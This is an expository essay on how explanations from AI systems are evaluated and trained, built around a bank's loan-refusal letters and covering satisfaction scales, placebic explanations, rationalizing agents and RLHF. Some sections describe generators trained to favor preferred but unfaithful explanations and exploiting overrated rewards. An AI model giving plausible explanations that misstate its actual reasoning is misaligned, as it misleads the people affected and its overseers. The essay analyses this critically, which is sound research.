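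Gyevnar and colleagues also concluded that it made no difference whether the driver was a person or a machine. They had told half of the writers that the car drove itself, and raters scored the two groups' explanations similarly. But the raters' questions always referred to a self-driving car, so the result shows more about how people write explanations of machines than about how people judge such explanations.

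Whether a purpose is a faithful explanation depends on the system. If a car's software compares possible actions by how safe they are, "it braked to avoid a collision" may describe the computation quite well. The bank's points system only adds three numbers, so citing the bank's wish to protect applicants would not describe its computation.

In *Explaining Agent Intentions*, Montese (2026) describes a way to infer a car's purposes from its behavior. Researchers list desires that the car might have, such as letting a pedestrian cross, and record what it does in each situation and what happens next. They define the car's intention to fulfill a desire as the probability that it will fulfill it from its current situation. An explanation can then cite a desire that the car is likely to fulfill.

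The probability can be high either because the car keeps choosing actions that lead to the result or because the traffic makes the result likely whatever the car does. Montese is developing a measure to distinguish these cases and questions how reliable such explanations would be for systems that contain language models.

It may be possible to explain some of a language model's behavior by citing its beliefs. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin (2026) inferred a single number from a model's outputs, treated it as the model's degree of belief, and tested whether it helped predict the model's answers to new prompts. The method worked well for highly capable models. Saying what such a model believes may therefore be a practical shorthand for describing its behavior, though a particular explanation can still cite the wrong belief.

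### "Because" and "if you had"

The bank could tell the woman that it refused her because she had not lived at her address for long, or that it would have approved her if she had lived there longer. The first is a causal explanation and the second is a counterfactual one. The psychologist Ruth Byrne thinks that people who hear "because" initially picture only what happened, while people who hear "if you had" picture both what happened and the alternative.

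Celar and Byrne (2023), in *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions*, compared the two types of explanation using an app that judged whether people had drunk too much to drive legally. Some participants had a less familiar version, which judged whether chemicals were safe to handle. In the first experiment, 177 people rated how helpful the explanations for 16 decisions were, then predicted the app's decisions in 16 new cases. They rated counterfactual explanations as more helpful than causal ones, but their predictions were no more accurate after counterfactual explanations.

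In the second experiment, participants made their own decisions about the new cases instead of predicting the app's. This time, the counterfactual explanations made them more accurate. Celar reports in *Explanations and Familiarity in XAI* that this advantage appeared only when the AI's decisions were correct.

So a higher rating can reflect a real benefit for one task and none for another, even when every explanation is true.

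In the driving study, counterfactual explanations got lower ratings than the others. Gyevnar and colleagues suggest that people think of a self-driving car as something with goals, and that a simple "if" statement leaves the goals out. The studies also differed in what they compared. Celar and Byrne worded the same content in two ways, whereas the writers in the driving study could suggest any change that would have made the car act differently. One wrote only that the car could have kept going and perhaps hit the pedestrians, which explains little.

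A counterfactual explanation also makes a claim that the bank can check by changing the application and scoring it again. People who narrowly passed averaged 30 points for time at their address. With 30 points instead of 8, the woman would have scored 68, and the bank would still have refused her. If she had also matched their average of 25 for existing debts, she would have scored 76 and passed. A letter that promised approval for a longer stay alone could therefore be false, even though her short time at her address was the main reason in that comparison.

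More recent research has tested the simulatability of language models, meaning how well people can predict a model's behavior after reading its explanations. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), 28 people predicted how GPT-4, a model from 2023, would answer follow-up questions. Its explanations raised their average confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, and for some types of question it didn't rise. Newer models may explain themselves better, but this result is a reason not to use people's confidence to measure simulatability.

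The researchers also had a language model judge the same questions, and it matched people's predictions only about 60% of the time. This is discouraging for anyone who wants to replace human participants with a program. Yang and colleagues had hoped for a similar replacement, since their theory needs people to draw their own maps before it can predict how others will read the AI's maps.

### Users who explain the system to themselves

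Robert Hoffman, who had worked on the psychology of explanation in DARPA's program, and his colleagues came to think that users do much of the explaining themselves. They think users collect clues about how a system works, form a guess, and revise it when the system surprises them. Earlier research had found that students learn more when they explain material to themselves, and Hoffman's group applies the same idea to AI. *Evaluating machine-generated explanations* (Hoffman et al., 2023) uses the term "spoon feeding" for the contrasting view that a system delivers an explanation and the user absorbs it.

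They rank explanations by how much they help users do this. Here are their seven levels, with examples from the loan case:

| Level | What the user gets | In the loan case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The features the system used | A letter that names her address and debts |
| 2 | Examples of correct decisions | Approved applicants who repaid |
| 3 | Examples of mistakes | Approved applicants who defaulted |
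| 4 | The system's rules | The points table and the pass mark |
| 5 | Reasons for its mistakes | Why it misjudges people who move for work |
| 6 | A way to explore contrasts | A form where she can change her details and see the new decision |
| 7 | A way for user and system to improve each other | She reports a confusing reason, and the system improves its explanations |

Saliency maps are at level 1, and so are both of the bank's letters. The income explanation ranks no lower than the address explanation because the scale ranks how much an explanation helps people reason, not whether it is faithful. Hoffman and colleagues used the scale to classify published systems and found that many still offered only low-level explanations. Their classification doesn't establish that users understand systems better when given higher-level explanations.

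There is some separate evidence that leaving users with work to do helps them. In an experiment on nutrition, people made better decisions and learned more when they saw an AI's explanations without its recommendations than when they saw both. They presumably had to think through the explanation to reach an answer. This won't suit users who only want to finish a task.

If readers build much of the explanation themselves, a faithful letter can still leave them with a false idea. The woman might read that she has not lived at her address for long and conclude that the bank distrusts tenants. She might then buy a home and score even lower, because moving would shorten her time at her address. Her rating of the letter would not reveal this mistake, because she would rate it with her own conclusion in mind.

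A form like the one at level 6 would let her find out without filing a second application. She could change only her time at the address and see whether waiting would be enough.

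## What user ratings of explanations measure

A bank that wants to know how applicants feel about its refusal letters can ask them for ratings. The meaning of a high score depends on what the bank asks, whom it asks and how it records the answers.

### Goodness and satisfaction

Psychologists in DARPA's explainable AI program wrote a questionnaire for collecting user ratings of explanations, and other researchers still use it. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, distinguished between an explanation's goodness and users' satisfaction with it. Goodness depends on features of the text, such as clarity and precision, so a judge can assess it without having used the system. The paper includes a checklist for independent judges, because the people who built a system should not grade its explanations. Satisfaction is how well users feel they understand the system.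 Only the users can report it, after they have worked with the system and received its explanations.

*Measures for explainable AI* (2023) contains later versions of both instruments. Judges answer yes or no to each item on the checklist, while users say how strongly they agree with each item on a five-point scale. Here are the satisfaction items in shortened form, with answers the woman might give after reading the income explanation:

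| Item | Her likely answer |
|---|---|
| I know from it how the tool works | Agree, though she is wrong |
| It is satisfying | Agree |
| It has sufficient detail | Agree |
| It seems complete | Agree, because she can't see what is missing |
| It tells me how to use the tool | Agree, since it suggests applying again with a higher salary |
| It is useful to my goals | Agree, until she tries that |
| It shows me how accurate the tool is | Disagree |

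No item covers whether the explanation describes what the system did. The accuracy mentioned in the last one is the system's. Adding an item about faithfulness would not help much, because the woman has no way of knowing the answer. *Measures for explainable AI* acknowledges that people may say they are satisfied when their understanding is "piecemeal or flawed."

The checklist and the scale have nearly the same items, so they differ mainly in who answers and when. An independent judge would be no better than the woman at spotting the false reason unless the judge could also see the points table.

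The scale has no question about whether the wording is easy to follow, so researchers need other questions to get a clarity rating. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) used two, including one on whether the explanations were easy to understand. It also measured satisfaction, but with the product or hotel that people had chosen. Two studies that report "satisfaction" can therefore be measuring different things.

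Even the standard scale varies. The version in *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) has an eighth item, on whether the explanations let users judge when to trust the system. Another scale, the System Causability Scale, has ten items, and *Measures for explainable AI* points out that it mixes goodness with satisfaction. Its first item is about whether the data included all the relevant known causes, which an applicant can't tell from a letter. When researchers translated this scale for *Quality of explanation of xAI from the prespective of Italian end-users* (2025), they dropped one item and reworded three others because of experts' judgments.

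In *Explainability in Focus*, a seminar report by Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), the philosopher Timo Speith describes a review of 160 publications that found nearly 250 properties for evaluating explainable AI, often with overlapping names.

### How researchers validated the scale

To choose the items, Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a DARPA meeting whether each one was essential, useful or unnecessary for measuring satisfaction. Most were computer scientists or other researchers, and only three called themselves psychologists. Hoffman's team counted both "essential" and "useful" as votes for an item and converted the results to a scale from −1 to 1, where a score above zero means that more than half of the voters supported the item. The averages for different professional groups ranged from 0.43 to 0.60, and the recommended minimum is 0.50.

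One item, that the explanation contained irrelevant details, confused many of these people, and the researchers dropped it. It was the only item on which agreement would have lowered the score. On the remaining scale, someone who tends to agree with questionnaire statements will appear satisfied with any explanation.

Votes of this kind show that specialists think the items belong on the scale, but the evidence that good explanations score higher was weak. Eight students and junior researchers rated good and bad explanations of how cruise control works, how computers predict hurricanes and how phones find directions. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00. The difference was large (1.5 standard deviations) but, with so few raters, not statistically significant by the usual standard. The bad explanations were sparse and contained irrelevant details and incorrect statements, so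 the result doesn't show which of these faults the raters noticed.

Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, objected that the scale was not designed for untrained people. The objection is a little unfair, because Hoffman's group intended it for users. But specialists chose the items, and the people who tried them out worked at a research institute.

Later studies usually report the scale's reliability, using a number called Cronbach's alpha. It measures how far the items rise and fall together. If there are *k* items and the average correlation between them is *r*, then in its simplest form

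> α = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

Alpha is 0 if the items are unrelated and 1 if they always agree, and researchers usually accept 0.70 or more. Hoffman and colleagues reported 0.86. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* (2026), a study of explanations for detecting fake reviews, also reported 0.86 for its satisfaction items. For *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI* (2025), Newen, Bodemer and colleagues translated eight items into German, gave them to 196 people and got 0.746. By the formula, eight items can reach that alpha with an average correlation of only about 0.27.

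A scale can be reliable without measuring what it is meant to measure. Applicants who like the income explanation will probably agree with most of the items, and those who dislike it will probably disagree with them. This would produce a high alpha even though the explanation is false.

High reliability also does not show that people distinguish one quality from another. *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* used separate scales for qualities including satisfaction, understandability, trust and persuasiveness, and each scale was reliable by itself. The paper treated these qualities as distinct partly because earlier research had done so.

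An average rating can also hide opposite reactions. In the German study, one group saw accuracy figures for a machine-learning model, and the other also saw a picture of the cases the model was uncertain about. The two groups were about equally satisfied. In written comments, some people called the picture helpful, while others found its background colors confusing.

### Scales, choices and buttons

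Instead of asking for a number, the bank could show people two letters and ask which they prefer, or put a thumbs-up and a thumbs-down button under each letter. These methods can give different results even if people's opinions stay the same. Suppose that three applicants read both letters and would rate them like this on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Income explanation | Address explanation |
|---|---|---|
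| Applicant A | 6 | 5 |
| Applicant B | 6 | 5 |
| Applicant C | 2 | 7 |
| **Average rating** | **4.7** | **5.7** |
| **Times preferred** | **2** | **1** |
| **Thumbs up, if people click it at 5 or more** | **2** | **3** |

The average favors the address explanation because C strongly prefers it. Averaging is fair only if C's five-point gap represents a preference five times as strong as A's one-point gap, and nobody knows whether it does. In a lecture at the University of Washington, Ranjay Krishna summarized a more general case against averaging ratings across people, made by Ethayarajh and colleagues in a 2022 paper. They suggest asking people how likely they are to prefer one text to the other. A might then say 60% and C 99%, which keeps some information about the strength of each preference without depending on how each person uses the rating scale.

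Asking applicants to choose between two letters avoids the problem of generous and strict raters, but it doesn't record how strongly they prefer one to the other. The result could be two to one even if all three applicants thought both letters were terrible.

The buttons record even less. In this example, they would make the address explanation look better without recording that A and B prefer the income explanation. The results also depend on who clicks. If only C is annoyed enough to click, the income explanation gets one thumbs-down and no other ratings.

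The choice of method also affects who can answer. An applicant normally receives one letter, so she can give it a rating or a thumbs-up but can't compare it with another. To get comparisons, the bank would probably have to pay people to read pairs of letters about someone else's loan. In Hoffman's terms, their answers would be closer to judgments of goodness than to reports of satisfaction.

### What moves the scores

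*Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (Domnich, Veski and colleagues, 2025) examines which qualities go with high satisfaction. It uses data from 206 people who had each rated 30 counterfactual explanations. One explanation told a 31-year-old woman with a high-school education that she would earn an above-average salary if she got a bachelor's degree. People rated their overall satisfaction from 1 to 6 and rated seven other qualities.

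After excluding ten people who had failed several quality checks, the researchers estimated how much satisfaction rose with each extra point on a quality, other things being equal:

| Quality | What a high rating means | Change in satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | The suggested change would bring about the result | +0.36 |
| Feasibility | The change is realistic | +0.36 |
| Completeness | The explanation is complete | +0.17 |
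| Complexity | The explanation is too complex | +0.08 |
| Consistency | The explanation is coherent | +0.07 |
| Fairness | The explanation is fair | +0.02 (not significant) |
| Understandability | The phrasing is easy to understand | −0.07 |

Together, the seven ratings accounted for about 76% of the variation in satisfaction. Without feasibility and trust, the figure fell to 58%.

People can often judge from experience whether a change is realistic, but they can only guess whether it would lead to a different decision. A letter that told the woman to pay off a credit card would probably be rated highly on both qualities, even if the bank's system ignored credit cards. The study did not test whether people's trust in the suggested changes was justified.

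Understandability comes closest to a clarity rating, and its negative coefficient is surprising. The seven ratings overlap a good deal, and most explanations got high marks for phrasing, so the estimate rests on the small amount of variation in understandability that the other ratings don't explain. It probably doesn't mean that clear wording puts people off, but it does suggest that clear phrasing adds little to satisfaction once an explanation seems realistic and believable.

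The figure for complexity is also hard to interpret, because the researchers' model fits a straight line, which can't represent a preference for the middle of the scale. People rated complexity from −2 (too simple) to 2 (too complex), with 0 as the ideal, and the most satisfied tended to answer near 0.

Ratings of feasibility, trust, consistency, fairness and completeness tended to rise and fall together. Domnich and colleagues think that people form one general impression of an explanation and let it guide most of their answers. If so, trust and satisfaction may be linked because both reflect that impression, and the bank might not raise satisfaction by improving only one quality. The researchers also found that some groups of people generally gave high ratings and others low ones. Experience with machine learning and a medical background were related to people's rating patterns. If each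 letter goes to different applicants, one letter can score higher than another just because its readers rate more generously.

Scores can even be high when there is no explanation to rate. Silva and colleagues had 286 people answer multiple-choice questions with the help of a software agent, which suggested the wrong answer to 5 of the 14 main questions. Seven groups saw different kinds of explanation and an eighth saw none. Everyone then filled in a 30-item survey about the explanations and the agent's reasoning, scored from 30 to 210. Among the groups that saw explanations, average scores ranged from 145 for tables of probabilities to 177 for counterfactual explanations. The group that saw no explanations gave an average of 158, well above the midpoint of 120.

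Some items were about how the agent reached its answers, and people without explanations may have felt they could work that out. Even so, much of the score evidently came from something other than the explanations. The score correlated with trust in the agent (0.56) and with how kind and intelligent the agent seemed (0.43), but only weakly with the number of questions people got right (0.15). The kind of explanation had no significant effect on accuracy.

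### Placebic explanations

A placebic explanation has the form of an explanation but gives the reader no new information. For example, a bank could write, "We refused your application because it did not meet our requirements for approval." The psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues introduced the idea in 1978, when they found that people would accept less informative excuses when the inconvenience was smaller. If ratings measured how much people learn from an explanation, placebic explanations should score badly.

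*Beyond Satisfaction* reviews several studies of AI that used placebic explanations, which convey no real information. In a 2019 study, a system that recommended healthy food seemed as trustworthy with placebic explanations as with real ones. In another study, placebic explanations increased trust when people thought a human had given them, but not when people thought a machine had.

In the paper's own experiment, Joe Shymanski and colleagues had 189 people learn to choose the best age to start claiming a US Social Security pension, which depends on things like how long a person will live and whether they are married. Three groups of 63 people practiced on ten cases and saw the right answer after each one. Two of the groups also read explanations from an AI agent, which were placebic for one group and informative for the other. For someone who should wait until 70, the placebic explanation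 was that filing at 70 gives that person the most benefits in the long run. The informative explanation was that the person has a long lifespan and should file later to get larger monthly payments.

All three groups then worked through ten new cases without explanations, for a bonus that shrank with each year of error.

| Group | Average error in practice (years) | Average error in the test (years) |
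|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 3.23 | 2.87 |
| Placebic explanations | 3.36 | 3.05 |
| Informative explanations | 2.95 | 2.52 |

People who had read informative explanations made significantly smaller errors in the test than people who had read placebic ones (p = 0.0025), but the two groups were about equally satisfied with the agent. Failing to find a difference in satisfaction would not show that the groups were similar, so the researchers tested whether any difference was smaller than half a point on the seven-point scale. The data narrowly supported this (p = 0.048).

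This is evidence that satisfaction ratings can miss a difference that a test detects, but the other results are less clear. Informative explanations led to higher bonuses than no explanations (p = 0.04) but did not significantly reduce errors (p = 0.07). People did not rate the agent lower for giving placebic explanations, but they were no more satisfied with the practice session than people who got no explanations. The experiment therefore gives no evidence that people like uninformative explanations.

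The wording of the questions also matters. The score for satisfaction with the agent combined three statements, two about enjoying the agent or the collaboration with it and only one about its explanations. A more specific score, for how much the explanations had helped, was somewhat higher for the informative explanations. The difference was not statistically significant, but the researchers could not rule out a meaningful difference.

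People who made smaller errors in the test were more satisfied with the practice session (a correlation of 0.39) and thought the explanations had helped them more (0.32), but the correlation for satisfaction with the agent was close to zero. Shymanski and colleagues take this to mean that ratings depend on how well people do, whatever explanations they received. The ratings may simply reflect what people already knew about their performance, because the test had shown them their error and bonus for every case before they answered these questions. A loan applicant gets no such feedback before she rates her letter.

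The researchers deliberately left out false explanations, which they regard as a separate problem. The income explanation gives the woman new, though false, information, so it isn't placebic and these results don't directly apply to it.

### Preference and performance

A loan officer reads explanations for a different reason from an applicant, because the officer may be able to overrule the system. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether people prefer the explanations that help them decide whether to overrule a system. Participants looked at photographs of meals and considered whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients. A simulated AI, which was right 75% of the time, explained its answers by either showing four plates it classed as similar or listing the main ingredients it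 had recognized.

In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would answer. In another, 65 people saw the AI's answer and made their own decision.

| Task | Measure | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI's answer | Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| | Trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| | Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Making one's own decision | Share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
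| | Trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| | Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| | Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who made their own decisions preferred and trusted the list of ingredients but were worse at catching the AI's mistakes with it. People who predicted the AI's answers had the opposite preference. Repeating both experiments produced the same main results.

The two kinds of explanation were about equally useful when the AI was right, which was most of the time, so the ratings did not lead to worse decisions overall. But the ratings did not predict which kind helps people notice an error, which is a large part of what the loan officer needs an explanation for.

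How researchers ask can also change which explanations people prefer. When 11 people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, eight preferred the similar plates. The group was small, but Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made people examine the explanations more carefully. A bank that interviewed people about its letters might therefore get different preferences from one that sent them a form.

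They also cite an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani that did use misleading explanations. People trusted a biased model almost ten times as much after reading these as after reading truthful explanations that revealed the bias. This experiment is closer to the income explanation, although it measured trust in the model, not satisfaction with the explanation.

Stumpf and colleagues recommend measuring users' perceived understanding as well as their actual understanding. The gap between the two shows whether users overestimate or underestimate how much they understand.

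### The rationalizing robot

Ratings can also depend on how human an explanation sounds. *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) describes a program that explains a game-playing agent's moves as if a person had made them. The game was a version of *Frogger*, in which the player has to get past moving obstacles. Twelve people thought aloud while playing, and the researchers turned their comments into rules for generating similar sentences. They then trained a neural network to translate each move, and the game state before and after it, into such a sentence.

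The network learned what a person might say when making a given move, but received no information about how the agent had chosen the move. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledged that a rationalization need not reflect the real decision process, but thought it could make up for this by being quick and easy for non-experts to follow.

In one study, 53 adults were asked to imagine that they depended on robots to fetch their food. They watched videos of three robots that acted identically, and ranked the robots by how satisfying the robots' statements were. One robot gave rationalizations, another only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and the third displayed numbers for how valuable its options were. The rationalizing robot was ranked first most often, and the robot with the numbers was ranked last most often. Of the three kinds of statement, the numbers are probably the closest to what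 such an agent computes.

Some participants liked the rationalizing robot because it was entertaining. One said it "felt like a friend rather than a robot." Others felt that its statements let them see into its mind, but the statements had nothing to do with how it chose its moves. The statements did usually fit the situation on the screen. In a separate test on three maps, the network's sentences matched the right rule 69% to 80% of the time.

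People may have preferred the rationalizing robot simply because it was the only one that gave a reason in words. To learn whether they prefer an invented reason to a real one, researchers would have to put both into equally natural language, much as in the bank's two letters.

### Ratings of reasoning traces

Many language models now write out steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer a question. In *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, Pal, Bau and Singh (2026) tested whether a trace from one model leads other models to the same answer. They deleted any sentences that gave the answer away, then had five models answer the question using the trace. On a set of medical calculations, shared traces raised the models' agreement from 25% to as much as 66%. This measure, which they call consistency, includes agreement on wrong answers.

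Fifteen researchers in computer science or healthcare then rated traces for some of these problems. The traces came from two single models and two combinations of models, in which some models proposed sentences and another selected them. The raters judged how clear the steps were, how easily the answer followed from them and how confident they were that they understood the reasoning. Their ratings tracked consistency more closely than accuracy.

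Pal and colleagues point out that this comparison rests on only four set-ups. Accuracy also barely varied between them. The models averaged between 38% and 40% correct with traces from the four set-ups, so even raters who could recognize good reasoning perfectly would have had almost no difference to detect.

The ratings varied much more. One set-up scored 1.58 points higher for clarity than another on a five-point scale, although models using their traces were right 40% and 39% of the time. The raters were also 1.36 points more confident that they had understood the clearer traces. Clarity may still have made the traces more useful to people in ways the models' answers don't show. The study did not have people work from the traces, because many participants lacked the expertise for the medical calculations.

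## How ratings are used to train an explanation generator

A bank that has collected ratings of its refusal letters can use them to train its explanation generator to write more letters like the ones people rated highly. Developers usually do this with reinforcement learning, in which a program receives a numerical reward for each output and becomes more likely to produce outputs that earn high rewards. When the rewards come from people's judgments, this is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

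### The training loop

For the bank, the loop would go like this:

1. **Sample explanations.** The generator writes several letters about the same refusal. They differ because it picks its words partly at random.
2. **Collect judgments.** People rate the letters or choose between pairs of them.
3. **Fit a reward model.** The bank trains a second model to predict how people would judge a new letter.
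4. **Update the generator.** The generator writes many more letters, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring letters more likely.
5. **Collect again.** People judge letters from the updated generator, and the bank refits the reward model.

The reward model saves labor because step 4 needs far more scores than people could supply. But unless some judges know the bank's points table, no part of the training process checks whether a letter matches how the system scored the applicant.

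Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) followed steps 1 to 4 using real people's judgments in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*. Participants read short social media posts and guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one. The explanations were lists of hints about what to look for in the post. The researchers collected 18,891 choices between pairs of these lists from 1,819 people, fitted a reward model to the choices, and used it to train Qwen 3.6, an openly available language model.

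The training achieved its immediate aim, as people preferred the trained generator's hints to those from an untrained commercial model in 62.2% of 550 new comparisons. But readers who used these hints classified only 54% of posts correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Shu and colleagues built this generator mainly as a comparison for another one, which they trained on readers' decisions instead of their preferences.

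### From choices to rewards

To turn choices into rewards, developers commonly use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It assigns each explanation a number r and assumes that the probability of preferring one explanation to another depends only on the difference between their numbers:

> P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

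The function σ turns any number into a probability. If two explanations have the same reward, people should choose each half the time.

Suppose people compare the bank's two letters and prefer the income explanation 62% of the time. The difference between the rewards must then be about 0.5, since σ(0.5) is 0.62. The rewards could be 1.0 for the address explanation and 1.5 for the income explanation, or 0 and 0.5. The choices determine only this difference, so a high reward doesn't mean that people thought a letter was good.

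In practice the reward model is a neural network that computes r from the text of an explanation. Developers fit it by minimizing this loss over all the comparisons they have collected:

> loss = −average of log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected))

With the 62% split, the loss is about 0.69 if the model gives both letters the same reward. It falls to 0.66 if the reward for the income explanation is higher by 0.5, and returns to 0.69 if it is higher by 1. Training therefore produces a gap of about 0.5, whatever made people prefer the income explanation. They might have preferred it because the wording was simpler, because the mechanism was plausible, or because they believed income was the true reason.

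### From rewards to a new generator

A generator that simply maximized its reward would send every applicant whichever letter scored highest. It might also drift into strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximize

> average reward − β × D(new generator, starting model)

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the new generator's probabilities have moved from the starting generator's. It is the average, over explanations the new generator writes, of log(new probability / starting probability). The number β sets how heavily training penalizes this movement.

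Suppose that the generator starts out writing the address explanation 70% of the time and the income explanation 30% of the time, with rewards of 1.0 and 1.5. If β is 0.5, three possible outcomes of training compare as follows:

| Share of income explanations | Average reward | Divergence | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (no change) | 1.15 | 0 | 1.15 |
| 54% | 1.27 | 0.12 | 1.21 |
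| 100% | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.90 |

The best possible share is 54%. One can calculate it directly, because the objective has an exact solution. Each explanation's starting probability gets multiplied by exp(r/β), and the results are then rescaled to add up to 1:

> new p(e) = starting p(e) × exp(r(e)/β) / Σ starting p(e′) × exp(r(e′)/β)

For the address explanation, 0.7 × exp(1.0/0.5) is 5.17. For the income explanation, 0.3 × exp(1.5/0.5) is 6.03. The income explanation's share is 6.03 out of 11.20, or 54%. With a weaker penalty, the same preferences have a larger effect:

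| β | Odds of the income explanation multiplied by | New share of income explanations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 54% |
| 0.25 | 7.4 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 148 | 98% |

At a β of 1, training multiplies the starting odds by the raters' odds, which are 62 to 38. Each halving of β squares that factor. When β is small, a 62% majority of the judgments can therefore decide nearly every letter.

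The same formula would increase accuracy if raters preferred the accurate letter. It only reweights explanations the generator can already write, so if the starting model never produced the address explanation, that explanation's probability would stay at zero however much people liked it.

In practice, training only approaches this solution. Shu and colleagues set β to 0.04, and at that value the generator in the loan example would almost certainly give the income explanation. But reward scales differ between systems, and developers usually stop training early. At each step of Shu and colleagues' training, the generator wrote eight explanations of the same post, and the algorithm compared the reward of each with the group's average. In the loan example, a group of ten letters might contain seven address explanations and three income explanations, with an average reward of 1.15. The algorithm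 would make the income explanation more likely because its reward is 0.35 above the average, and the address explanation less likely because its reward is 0.15 below.

### Why developers collect judgments again

A reward model learns from explanations written by an earlier version of the generator. As the generator changes, it produces explanations unlike the ones the reward model learned from, and training favors any that the reward model scores too highly.

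Shu and colleagues measured an error of this kind in the generator they trained on decisions. Its rewards came from a model that predicted how likely a reader was to classify a post correctly after seeing the hints. The model predicted that readers would be right 71.2% of the time with this generator's hints, but they were right only 63.7% of the time. For hints from three generators that the researchers had trained in other ways, the model's predictions were either correct or too low.

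Readers still did better with this generator's hints than with any others, so an imperfect reward model can be useful. But the reward model's score overstated the improvement, which the researchers learned only by collecting new judgments from people. They kept the reward models fixed during training, so they used these judgments as a test rather than to begin a second round of training.

### Filtering the candidates

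A bank can use people's judgments without changing the generator. It can have the generator write several letters, score them with a filter based on those judgments, and send the letter with the highest score.

Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021), in *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, built a filter of this kind for GPT-3, a language model from 2020. They gave GPT-3 a question with its correct answer and had it write an explanation. Three crowdworkers then judged whether the explanation was acceptable. For commonsense questions, all three accepted GPT-3's default explanation in 46.3% of cases. When the researchers sampled four more explanations with some randomness, at least one of the five won unanimous approval in 79.5% of cases. For the harder task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the figure rose from 31.5% to 51.2%.

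The added explanations were worse on average, and all three judges accepted only about a quarter of those for commonsense questions. The gain came from having more explanations to choose from, but someone still had to pick a good one. The researchers therefore trained a classifier on the crowdworkers' yes-or-no judgments to do this, and it selected acceptable explanations more reliably than the alternatives they compared it with. Asking people for a yes or no is also cheaper than having them write example explanations.

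The acceptability judgments reflected content as well as style, but their connection to content was weak. Acceptability correlated 0.31 with grammar, 0.17 with factual accuracy and 0.05 with whether an explanation contained new information. The judgments did not reflect faithfulness, because GPT-3 was justifying an answer that the researchers had given it.

Filtering can amplify a preference just as much as reinforcement learning can. Suppose the bank's generator writes five letters and a filter always ranks the income explanation above the address explanation. The bank sends the address explanation only if all five letters give it. The probability of that is 0.7 to the fifth power, or 17%, so 83% of applicants get the income explanation. This is more than the 76% that resulted from training at a β of 0.25.

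### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization, which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model and trains the generator on the comparisons themselves. It relies on the exact solution given above. If one knows how much training has changed an explanation's probability, one can work backward to the reward that would have caused the change:

> r(e) = β log(new p(e) / starting p(e)) + constant

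The constant is the same for both explanations in a comparison, so it drops out of the difference between their rewards. Putting that difference into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

> loss = −average of log σ(β log(new p(preferred) / starting p(preferred)) − β log(new p(rejected) / starting p(rejected)))

The only unknowns left are the generator's new probabilities, which the developer can adjust directly. In the loan example with β at 0.5, the loss is lowest when the income explanation has a 54% share, as before. The method removes a step but keeps its assumptions, including that the preferred explanation is the one to write more often. It also learns only from the pairs that people have judged, whereas a reward model can score new letters as the generator writes them.

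### Learning from users' responses

If the bank has only a few standard letters, it can use a bandit algorithm, which keeps a running estimate of how highly applicants rate each letter. The algorithm might send the highest-rated letter so far to 90% of applicants and a randomly chosen letter to each of the rest, so that it keeps collecting ratings of the others.

The estimates can also depend on the user. In 2018, James McInerney and colleagues described a system of this kind for a music-streaming service. It learned which recommendations to make and which explanations each user responded to, and it increased engagement in a test with live users. Users didn't have to rate anything, because the system learned from what they listened to after seeing a recommendation and its explanation. An explanation that gets someone to press play is persuasive, but it may not give the real reason for the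 recommendation.

### Where recent systems get their rewards

Several recent papers train explanation generators with reinforcement learning, but they use people's judgments less than their descriptions may suggest. *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards* (Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) trains a generator to explain why one sentence follows from another or contradicts it. *HF4Rec* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) and *Shielded RecRL* (Tiwari and Chauhan, 2026) each describe a system that explains product recommendations. *LLMs for Explainable Business Decision-Making* (Cheng, Wang and Ghose, 2026) deals with mortgage decisions, so it is the closest to the bank's letters.

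| System | Source of the reward | What people did | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shu and colleagues, preference version | A model fitted to people's choices | Supplied the choices and judged the result | People preferred its hints in 62% of comparisons |
| Bailleux and colleagues | A model fitted to a ranking fixed in advance | Wrote the top-ranked explanations | Quality score of 4.1 out of 5, against 3.2 with Bradley–Terry rewards |
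| Tang and colleagues | A language model's scores | Wrote a few scoring examples and checked a sample | The language model's persuasiveness scores rose by 0.2 to 0.6 on a three-point scale |
| Tiwari and Chauhan | A formula for length, keywords and grammar | Read samples for errors | Simulated clicks rose 22.5% |
| Cheng and colleagues | Matching lenders' decisions, then formulas for readability and politeness | Judged the result | Consumers preferred its messages in 78% of comparisons |

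Only the system in the first row learned from people's judgments of explanations.

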